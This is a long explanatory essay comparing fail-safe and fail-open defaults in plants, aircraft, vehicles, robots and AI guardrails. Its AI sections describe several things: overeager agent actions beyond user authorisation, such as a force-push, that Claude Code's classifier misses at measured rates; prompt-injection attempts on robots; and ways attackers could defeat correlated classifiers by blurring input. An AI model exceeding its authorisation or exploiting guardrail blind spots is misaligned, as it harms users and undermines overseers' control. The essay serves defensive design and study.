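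An AI safeguard can pass a weak test in the same way. The regular test phrase suggested earlier shows that a filter is running, but not that it can read the twentieth page of a scan. Test inputs have to enter where real letters do and cover the kinds of input most likely to fail.

Testing and repair often require a *bypass*, which takes a sensor out of service while the plant keeps running. In a two-of-three system, engineers must then decide how to count the missing sensor's vote. If it counts as "safe", both remaining sensors have to detect danger before the plant stops, and the average chance of failure rises from 0.0004 to 0.02 during the bypass. If it counts as "danger", either remaining sensor can stop the plant, which is safer but means that one false reading causes a shutdown. The chance of such a shutdown during a one-week bypass is about 0.4%, which many plants would accept.

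A fourth sensor avoids the dilemma, because the other three can still work as a two-of-three system while one is bypassed. A forgotten bypass is worse than either choice, so each bypass should expire automatically and have a named person responsible for it.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers a safety system to include the parts that detect a fault, make the decision and act on it, along with any supporting service whose failure could impair them. Maintenance, testing and calibration count as supporting services. By that standard, a guardrail includes its text recognition and the staff procedure for updating it.

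### How false alarms weaken protection

The faulty circuit at Fort Totten had intermittently registered trains that did not exist, which are right-side failures, since December 2007, 18 months before the collision. Across the Metro, track circuits produced about 5,000 false "occupied" alarms and 3,000 "vacant" alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits caused most of them.

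The transit authority responded by classing these alarms as minor, so the computer acknowledged and deleted them after 60 seconds if no controller did. Its display software also removed any train whose signal vanished for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm, to clear more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers and that nobody could have expected them to notice the coming collision.

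The crew that installed the new component had reported on 17 June that the circuit was behaving erratically. The resulting work order was still open five days later. Their supervisor told investigators that a technician with a faulty circuit should shut it down and deal with the consequences later, but that "the mentality now is move trains".

False alarms have also led people in the oil industry to switch off warnings. An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in April 2010. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that July that the general alarm was set not to sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. Transocean, the rig's owner, defended the setting as accepted maritime practice.

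In both cases people found the protection too noisy to tolerate, so they weakened it. Engineers evaluating a fail-closed safeguard should therefore account for the chance that someone will disable it. Suppose a single sensor fails on demand 1% of the time, but spurious trips lead staff to bypass it for one month a year. The plant then lacks protection more than 9% of the time. Using a two-of-three system that staff leave switched on would be far safer, as would repairing the few sensors that cause most of the spurious trips.

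### Checks that share inputs or training data

Several assumptions behind the two-of-three formula fail for AI guardrails. The formula suits a pressure sensor, which works until it breaks and then misses every emergency until someone repairs it. A classifier may miss one kind of harmful sentence from its first day in service while catching the others. A failure rate per year is therefore of little use to the operator, who needs to know what share of harmful inputs the classifier misses. Repeating the same test every month will not reveal a weakness that the test does not cover.

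Unlike high pressure in a plant, an attacker can also deliberately try different wordings until one gets past all the guardrails. The inputs that matter most are therefore the ones on which the checks fail together.

Shared components cause the most obvious problem. Suppose the document assistant sends each letter's text to three classifiers and blocks the letter if at least two detect harm. Each classifier misses 5% of harmful letters. If their errors were independent, the vote would miss only about 0.7%. But if text recognition returns nothing for 2% of harmful letters, all three classifiers receive the same empty text, and the overall miss rate rises to about 2.7%. Adding more classifiers could not bring it below 2%. If attackers blur half of their letters so that text recognition returns nothing, the vote misses at least half of them, unless the operator holds letters with no text.

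Shared training data has a similar effect even when every model receives the full text. Larson and Leach's document classifiers were all trained on the same faulty labels, so they would have voted unanimously for the wrong answer on the placeholder pages. Guardrails from different vendors may also share a base model or public dataset, so coming from different vendors is weak evidence that they are independent.

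The closest equivalent to a different kind of sensor is a check that uses other evidence. For a scanned letter, that could be a model that reads the page image directly. For an agent's command, it could be a fixed rule about which files the agent may change, which doesn't depend on interpreting text. As with paired text readers, the operator should measure how often the checks are wrong on the same input.

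### A flood barrier that closes without its lights

The Princess Marijke locks in the Netherlands connect the Rhine to the canal that leads to Amsterdam. Normally, ships pass through an open flood barrier. When the Rhine is high, the barrier closes and ships use two locks instead. Traffic lights signal when ships may enter, and a sensor on each light reports what the light is showing.

In *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour*, Groote and Volk (2025) precisely model how a ship lock's control software should behave when lights, motors or sensors fail. In their model, the lock gates can move only when the lights show red. If a light fails, the gates stay where they are, because a ship might be entering. Groote and Volk worked mainly from public documents, so the real software may differ.

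The flood barrier has a different rule. The operator still has to set its lights to red, but the barrier can close even if the lights then show something else or fail completely. Otherwise, as Groote and Volk point out, one broken bulb could lead to a flood. Strictly speaking, the check on the lights fails open, since the barrier can close when nobody can confirm that ships have a red signal. This may endanger a ship, but a flood may endanger everyone who lives behind the barrier.

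The emergency button needs a similar exception. Pressing it stops all moving parts, which is right if a gate is about to crush a boat but wrong if the water is rising. In the model, the operator can cancel the emergency and close the barrier whatever the sensors report, as long as the software can still send commands and receive replies.

Groote and Volk used a program to check 53 such requirements against the model's possible behaviour. This kind of check can miss faults if the list of requirements is incomplete. An earlier project had automatically generated a controller for the same locks from written requirements, but the list omitted an essential one, and the controller could start the engines during an emergency. That project's simulations had not revealed the mistake. Groote and Volk also asked experts whether a traffic light should be able to return to green while an emergency is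 still active. The experts agreed that the question was relevant but had no answer.

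## Aircraft, road vehicles and robots that cannot simply stop

A train held at a red signal is delayed but safe, whereas an aircraft that stops flying falls, a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and a robot arm that stops abruptly can throw whatever it is carrying. Where stopping is dangerous, engineers use *fail-operational* design, which keeps a needed function working after a fault.

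The function can be reduced, and it only has to last until the machine reaches a state it can safely stay in. An airliner over an ocean may need hours, a car may need a minute to get off the road, and a robot arm may need less than a second to slow down without spilling a drink.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French investigators at BEA, in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the trouble began when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

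The A330 has three airspeed measurements, and its flight-control computers normally use the middle value. If one measurement differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both. Ice can affect several probes at once, so the computers also check for a drop of more than 30 knots in one second, which is how they detected the fault on flight 447.

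The autopilot and automatic thrust control then disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The normal mode prevents the A330 from stalling (losing lift because the wing meets the air at too steep an angle), even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. The reduced mode provides only a stall warning, so the aircraft can stall if the pilots don't respond correctly.

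The default therefore handed control to the crew. The captain was resting, and neither copilot had in-flight training in manual handling or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The cockpit messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but not the cause, which was that the computers had found the speeds inconsistent. The pilot flying raised the nose sharply, and within a minute the aircraft had climbed out of its safe range of flight. The displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

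Some of the smaller defaults made matters worse. Thrust failed stale, meaning it stayed at its last setting when the automatic control disconnected. Seconds earlier, that control had reduced thrust to slow the aircraft slightly, so the engines stayed at 84% of their reference speed when level flight needed 95%.

The stall warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of the airflow. To prevent false alarms, the system treats their readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. During the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped, just as it would have if the stall had ended. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, the pilot then raised the nose and the warning stopped.

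The guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed and came back automatically when two of them matched, whereas the autopilot would not have re-engaged until someone pressed a button. BEA suggests that the bars' return made them more believable, although at one point they showed a command to raise the nose as the aircraft approached the stall. A component that has rejected its inputs should probably not resume providing guidance until someone has confirmed that it is working.

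Handing control to the crew had seemed adequate because earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings had stayed close to their flight path. BEA found that those crews had often not applied the official procedure either. The safety case relied on the assumption that pilots would steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, but on flight 447 surprise disrupted both steps.

The procedure used pitch (the angle of the nose) and thrust, which can both be controlled without an airspeed reading. Since ice usually blocks the probes for only a minute or two, a computer could in principle hold suitable pitch and thrust settings for that long. Its settings might be wrong in severe turbulence, but the crew would have time to work out what had failed.

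### The 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS kept acting on a bad reading. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's engines, which are larger and sit further forward than those of the previous 737, make the control column feel too light in some extreme manoeuvres. When the wing meets the air at a high angle, MCAS tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down, which makes the column feel heavier as the pilot pulls back.

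Indonesian investigators, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), found that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single angle sensor. On that flight, in October 2018, the sensor was a replacement that had been miscalibrated during a repair. Its wrong reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, according to a review by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020). When a pilot corrected the tail with an electric switch and released the switch, MCAS reset, and after five seconds it pushed the nose down again. These commands moved the tail so far that the pilots could no longer compensate with the control column alone.

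All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the investigation, which found four nose-down movements that the crew had not commanded and again blamed a single faulty angle input.

The FAA distinguishes two kinds of sensor failure. A broken wire produces a "detected failed" condition, in which the computer that reads the sensor stops marking its data as valid. A bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor produces "valid erroneous" data, which is wrong but still marked as valid. Misread text also reaches a classifier with nothing to mark it as wrong.

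The revised software compares the aircraft's two angle sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. Boeing based the limit on the sensors' tolerances and the normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. This check can miss smaller errors and errors that affect both sensors equally. The new software therefore also allows only one MCAS command each time the angle rises above the threshold, and it limits how far MCAS can move the tail so that the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column.

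Switching MCAS off is acceptable because the aircraft remains controllable without it. Boeing needs MCAS to meet the rules on how the control column feels, but only in conditions that airliners do not normally fly in. Tests showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour meets the rules with or without MCAS. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is right. That is enough for a function that can switch off, but a function that has to continue needs a third sensor or some other source of evidence.

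Under the new default, a light indicates the failure when the sensors disagree, and the pilots don't have to do anything in response. When the A330's autopilot disconnected, by contrast, its pilots had to start flying the aircraft immediately.

Boeing's original design depended much more on quick reactions. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault, cut power to the tail motor and landed safely. The FAA took this as evidence that an average crew could cope, and after the first crash it ordered a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX. It later required that safe flight after any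 foreseeable failure of the tail system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

### What counts as a safe stop on a road

If an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue a trip, it should reach a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE International's standard J3016, which sets out the levels of driving automation, calls this a *minimal risk condition*. Depending on the fault, the vehicle might stop in its lane, pull off the road or return to a depot.

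Stopping in the lane is the easiest of these to achieve and often the most dangerous. Suppose a car with a failing sensor could reach the hard shoulder in 20 seconds, but would wait 20 minutes for help if it stopped in its lane. The wait is 60 times as long as the drive, so if the shoulder is safe, driving there is better unless each second of impaired driving is more than 60 times as dangerous as a second stopped in the lane. On a quiet side street the two risks may be much closer, so a car needs a different ranking of these options for each kind of road.

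### Uber's test car

One night in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported its investigation of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not reliably predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

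The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency action so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene during that delay, but the driver had been looking at a phone. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact and hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software detected the danger would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph.

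Uber delayed braking because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind, which can injure someone. But at 43 mph, the car lost about 19 metres of room to stop for each second spent checking. Gentle braking during the check would have preserved more of that distance and done little harm in a false alarm. The software's classifications also differed only in what kind of object was there, and the presence of an object was enough reason to slow down.

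### Cameras that cannot see

A car must detect poor visibility before it can slow down for it. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. The inquiry followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the software could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

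In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall but is not a finding of a defect. The agency said that in the crashes it had reviewed, the software either did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. If so, Tesla's software failed open in practice, because the car continued at speed without the view of the road it needed.

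A late warning is of little use because the main fallback is to slow down, which takes distance. A car travelling at 65 mph that starts braking half a second after an obstacle becomes visible, and slows by 5 metres per second squared, needs about 99 metres to stop. If fog limits its cameras to 60 metres, it must already be travelling at about 49 mph or less to stop in time. The software therefore has to measure the cameras' range as conditions worsen. If it detects the problem only after missing an obstacle, the driver gets control too late to act.

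### Waymo at dark traffic lights

Some of Waymo's robotaxis blocked traffic in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit almost a third of the city. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask Waymo to confirm that it is safe to continue. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

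Waiting for confirmation is a cautious default that causes little disruption when one car meets one dark traffic light. The trouble came when the whole fleet did it at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and enough staff to answer ten requests a minute. If each car normally asks for help once every five hours of driving, the fleet makes about three requests a minute, and cars hardly wait.

In a power cut, each car might request help once every 30 minutes of driving, ten times the usual rate. If every car kept moving, the fleet would make 33 requests a minute. The staff could answer only ten a minute, even with three times as many people as the fleet usually needs, so a queue would form. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue would stop growing once only 300 cars were still driving and making ten requests a minute. The other 700 would be standing at junctions, waiting an average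 of 70 minutes for an answer.

If the company instead parked 750 cars at the kerb early, the remaining 250 would make about eight requests a minute, which the staff could handle. Almost as many cars would be carrying passengers, and few would block a junction. Waymo eventually did something similar when it paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves.

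Recovery can also be difficult. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car independently.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This moves the default towards failing open. The added risk depends on how often staff used to correct a car's plan, which is missing from Waymo's account. Information about power cuts can also be late or wrong. A car should still be able to pull over without remote help, because the same power cut could disable the mobile network it uses to contact staff.

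Waymo also cites more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and a record of improving road safety. But crash records do not measure how often a stopped fleet delays an ambulance, so an operator should track blocked junctions and delays to emergency vehicles separately.

### Robots with a few permitted emergency actions

Robots controlled by language models need a default for when a safeguard cannot check the next action. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) propose refusing ordinary actions while keeping a few emergency ones available. Before a task, an authorised person signs a digital description of the task, including the robot, the objects it may handle, the places it may go and an expiry time. A program then checks each action the language model proposes against this description, and a separate safety check must also approve the action.

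In one example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to Nurse Station 101 when its camera captures a notice redirecting all packages to Station 103. The language model plans a safe route to Station 103, but the program rejects it because a notice has no authority to change the signed destination. The robot can stop and ask, or wait for a newly signed instruction.

The program also rejects ordinary actions if a field is missing, its information about the robot's state is out of date, or the check itself crashes. For emergencies, a separate policy can authorise actions in advance under narrow conditions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. Chepuri and Srivastava also warn against letting the robot's controller carry out the model's unchecked plan when the checking program crashes.

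In 240 attempts to make two language models depart from their signed task, the models proposed a forbidden action 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. The tests used symbolic actions without a physical robot or simulator, so they did not show whether the emergency actions would leave a real robot in a safe state.

Emergency actions need conditions because an attacker who can trigger one at will can use it to abort a robot's work. In one early test, AuthGuard-R accepted an unwarranted return to base because the policy's writers had forgotten to require a low battery. It rejected the same action once they added that condition.

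An emergency action that is allowed only under certain conditions can be blocked when the program lacks the evidence to check them. If the robot's information about its own state is out of date, the program may be unable to confirm that the battery is low and would refuse to let the robot return. The sensors used to check an emergency condition should therefore be independent of those whose failure is likely to trigger it. At least one emergency action, such as calling for help, should require no evidence.

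### When the load changes the fallback

Even a permitted emergency action can cause harm in the wrong circumstances. A robot that is squeezing someone's hand should let go, but letting go would be dangerous if it were holding a pan of hot oil. Abandoning the task would still leave the robot holding the pan. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue that a robot must keep a safe response available as its load and surroundings change.

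In one experiment, a robot arm carrying water had to stop. When the controller ignored the movement of the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. Accounting for the liquid lengthened the stop to 0.87 seconds and reduced the tilt to 5.3 degrees. At one metre per second with even braking, the gentler stop would need about 7 cm more room. The experiment tested one movement of a fixed arm, and a robot that also has to keep its balance could need much more room.

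A machine can gain that extra room only by detecting the danger earlier. Tsai and colleagues imagine a household robot that delivers an empty container and then one full of water. If a person steps in front of it, its usual stop works when the container is empty but throws water towards the person when the container is full. A gentler stop avoids both the collision and the spill only if it begins soon enough.

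They suggest adding a fast safety layer that can react without waiting for the robot's slower reasoning, and predicting when a safe response is about to become impossible. The fast layer needs information about what the robot is carrying, or it may choose the wrong stop. If the robot's sensors cannot determine whether a container is full, the robot should move slowly enough for the gentler stop to work. It would then sometimes carry an empty cup more slowly than necessary, but this is much less harmful than scalding someone.

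### Planning the fallback before the failure

A designer can start by listing the states a machine could still reach after each failure. The designer should assume that the failed component is unavailable, along with anything that shares its power, network or software. The table applies this to four of the cases above.

| Failure | Reachable states, least harmful first | What the best state requires |
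| --- | --- | --- |
| An airliner loses its airspeed readings | Steady flight at a suitable pitch and thrust; uncontrolled climb and stall | Control that does not depend on airspeed, and a crew that knows what has failed |
| A 737 MAX's angle sensors disagree | MCAS off; MCAS acting on a wrong reading | A second sensor, and an aircraft that handles acceptably without MCAS |
| Robotaxis meet dark lights across a city | Careful driving to a kerb; waiting at a junction; crossing without checking for traffic | A rule that the car can apply by itself, and free space at the kerb |
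| A household robot loses sight of its route while carrying a hot drink | Drink on a nearby surface; robot holding still; abrupt stop and spill | Knowledge of the load, a surface within reach and time to slow down |

Ranking these states by harm requires considering everyone they affect and how long each will last. A robot can safely hold a hot drink still for a minute, but this becomes less safe once its battery runs low or a child reaches for the cup. The ranking also depends on time and place, since waiting at a junction might be tolerable at three in the morning but dangerous outside a fire station.

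The machine then has to keep in reserve whatever it needs to reach the best state. A car in fog does this by travelling slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, and a delivery robot does it by keeping enough charge to get out of a corridor. If the reserve starts to run out, the machine should fall back while it still can. Falling back early means giving up some tasks it would probably have completed, so designers must weigh the lost work against the harm of being stranded.

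An operator with many machines also needs to limit how many depend on the same fallback at once. It cannot forbid a faulty car to stop, but it can limit the number of cars in a district to what the kerb space and remote staff can handle, and park some of them as soon as requests for remote help begin to rise. The right test for this limit is a simultaneous failure of many cars, because disabling one car at a time would never have produced Waymo's backlog.

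Stopping a software agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. Suppose an AI agent is moving a customer database, and its guardrail times out after the agent has deleted the old copy but before it has written the new one. Blocking the next command would leave the customers with no records. To prevent this, the operator could have the guardrail review the whole move before it begins, require the agent to keep the old copy until the new one works, and approve in advance the one command that restores the old copy.

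## Human review and restricted service as alternatives to passing or blocking

When a safeguard cannot give a verdict, the operator has options besides passing or blocking the input. The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | For the blurred letter | How the response itself can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn and continue | The assistant reads the letter, with a note that part of it went unchecked | Nobody acts on the warning |
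| Ask for better input | The user gets a request for a clearer scan | The user has no better copy or never replies |
| Run a second check | A different model reads the page image | It makes the same mistake as the first |
| Restrict what is possible | The assistant summarises the letter but cannot send email or open other files | The harm does not depend on the features removed |
| Hold for a person | A reviewer looks at the letter | The reviewer is absent, overloaded or inattentive |
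| Stop | The assistant rejects the letter | An honest user gets no help |

The order is only approximate because delay also does harm. A user whose letter waits a week for review may be worse off than one who gets an immediate refusal and phones the hospital. Asking for better input also puts work on the user. A patient whose eye photograph is rejected, for example, may have to travel to the clinic again.

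### Two stages and a warning in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these responses. It denies an action when no verdict arrives, but most of its design deals with verdicts that may be wrong. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, searches and edits inside the user's project skip the classifier because they do little harm or are easy to reverse. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go first to a model that answers only yes or no and has instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again, but reasons in writing before deciding.

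Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

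The second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged, so it can clear false alarms and mistakenly allow overeager actions, but it cannot block anything the first stage passed. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common overeager actions are. If missing an overeager action is 200 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the second stage is worthwhile as long as fewer than about one in 260 of the actions it could affect are overeager.

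The miss rate is uncertain, since 17% of 52 is only nine actions and the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording it found did more harm than good.

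After a block, the session continues. Claude receives the reason, along with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. In an unattended run there is no user to ask, so Claude Code ends the process.

That limit rarely interrupts harmless work because the false-alarm rate is low. At 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions on average to accumulate 20 false blocks. With the first stage alone, it would need about 235, and a user who left a long task running would often come back to find it paused.

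Auto mode restricts suspicious text less than suspicious actions. A separate check scans web pages, files and other tool output for prompt injection before Claude reads them. If any text looks like an attack, Claude still receives it, but with a warning to distrust it and return to the user's request.

A warning is enough here, as with an unreviewed subagent report, because any later command still has to pass the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions but no tool output, so text on the page cannot influence it directly.

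### How often people catch a dangerous command

Claude Code previously asked users to approve each risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well such approval works. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

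The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Using both the testers and the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That 5% catch rate is well below the testers' overall rate. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so the two checks do not fail independently.

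Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it made that product the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The setting may also have made people look worse than they are, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer in charge of a live customer database might read more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The gap is so wide that the classifier would probably still have outperformed people under other conditions, though 13.6% is a poor guide to any particular team.

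Records of real use also support this, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do different work.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that alone does not show carelessness, since most prompts are for harmless commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The two rates are not directly comparable, because plans give people more to disagree with and a bad plan need not be dangerous. Still, people evidently push back when a question is infrequent and about something they understand. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production systems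 themselves. That advice is consistent with the experiment if such reviews are rare, because someone who checks one database migration a week is in a very different position from a tester facing a fifty-first prompt.

### What a weak reviewer costs

The earlier calculations assumed that a review always settles the question correctly. Suppose instead that reviewers catch a share c of harmful letters and never reject a harmless one. Under attack, the document assistant's unreadable pile holds 2,048 letters, 50 of them harmful. At 0.25 per review, the reviews cost 512, and each harmful letter that gets through costs 200. The total is

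512 + (1 − c) × 50 × 200 = 512 + 10,000 × (1 − c).

Blocking the whole pile costs 1,998, so review is cheaper only if c is above about 85%.

| Share of harmful letters caught | Total cost of review |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 512 |
| 85% | 2,012 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 8,812 |
| 13.6% (testers overall) | 9,152 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 10,012 |

Passing the whole pile unread costs 10,000, so using tired reviewers who catch 5% of harmful letters is slightly worse than using none. If reviewers also reject harmless letters, each percentage point in that error rate adds about 20 to the cost. When scanners blur letters at random, even perfect reviewers aren't worth using, because 2,000 reviews cost 500 and passing the pile unread costs only 400.

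Letters differ from shell commands, and a reviewer who knows that every letter in the pile is suspect will probably catch more than 13.6%. But the reviewer may not be able to read the blurred page either, and would then have to guess. Reviewers therefore need a way to request a clearer copy and to record "cannot tell" as their finding.

The operator can measure c by planting letters it knows are harmful in the queue, without telling reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers catch all 19 of 19 planted letters, the operator can be 95% confident that they catch more than 85% of letters like those. If reviewers miss one, the operator needs 30 planted letters to reach the same conclusion. Planting letters also makes harmful ones less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert. The operator should include some near the end of a shift.

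### Gun detection in schools

A correct human decision doesn't help if it doesn't reach the people who act. In October 2025, police officers with drawn weapons surrounded 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and ordered him to the ground. Government Technology reports that he had been eating a bag of chips after football practice. The school uses Omnilert, software that searches security-camera images for guns and sends possible sightings to people for review.

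The reviewers did their job. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 safety staff, including one person who worked with the county police, had examined and cancelled it. But at 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

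The principal had received the original alert by text message, as had other staff who were meant only to be aware of it. According to the Baltimore Banner's account of findings by the state's inspector general for education, the principal opened the video, paused it and enlarged the image, and someone doing that on a phone can easily overlook a second message cancelling the alert. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department.

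People looking at the alert may overlook a cancellation sent as a separate message. It would be safer for the link in the alert to open on the word "cancelled", so that nobody could look at the picture without learning the result of the review. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app, which gives everyone the same view, and that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. The district could also wait until after review to alert the principal. That would have prevented this mistake, but if the gun had been real, people in the building would have learned of it a minute or two later.

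Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, so reviewers cancel nearly all of them. They face the same pressure to decide by habit as the testers who approved one harmless command after another, but here the habit would lead them to dismiss a real gun.

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. A district spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) that the software did not detect the pistol. Omnilert's chief executive explains in Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that the system sends a picture to a person for verification when a gun becomes visible. Because the software missed the pistol, the reviewer had no picture to verify.

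The district said the shooter was too far from the cameras. Omnilert told WPLN News that its software ran on only about a quarter of the school's cameras and that the one in the cafeteria was pointing at another part of the room. A wounded student is suing Omnilert, so the company has a reason to blame the cameras' placement. On either account, no camera running the software had a usable view of the gun. The software therefore did not examine the scene, but anyone watching for alerts would have seen none, just as if it had examined the area and found no gun.

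A reviewer who receives only alerts can correct false positives but not false negatives. Auto mode's second stage has the same limitation. The usual remedy is to send reviewers a sample of what the detector did not flag. Guns in schools are so rare that a sample of ordinary footage would almost never contain one, so a district would learn more by carrying a replica gun past every camera while the building is empty. Antioch had an unplanned test of this kind after the shooting, when Omnilert issued alerts for responding officers' guns.

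### Restricted service when a user's age is uncertain

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would "take the safer route" when it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information, and give that person the under-18 version of ChatGPT. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the system OpenAI began rolling out that January. A model estimates age from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when it is active and how it is used. If the account may belong to a minor, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and depictions of self-harm.

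Since August 2026 the restricted version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. It also avoids romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). An adult placed in it by mistake can still study, write and ask most questions, so the mistake does much less harm than locking the account would. Because B is low, OpenAI can restrict accounts on weaker evidence than it would need to close them.

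ChatGPT's age detection makes mistakes in both directions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adult subscribers placed in teen mode, but gives no error rate. For the opposite mistake, The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI's default for uncertain cases did not protect those minors, because the system had classified them as adults. The rate may have fallen since, as OpenAI keeps refining the model.

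Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly restricts 5% of the adults. Then 12 minors get the adult version, while 88 minors and 45 adults get the teen version. About a third of the restricted users are adults, even though the system restricts only 5% of adults.

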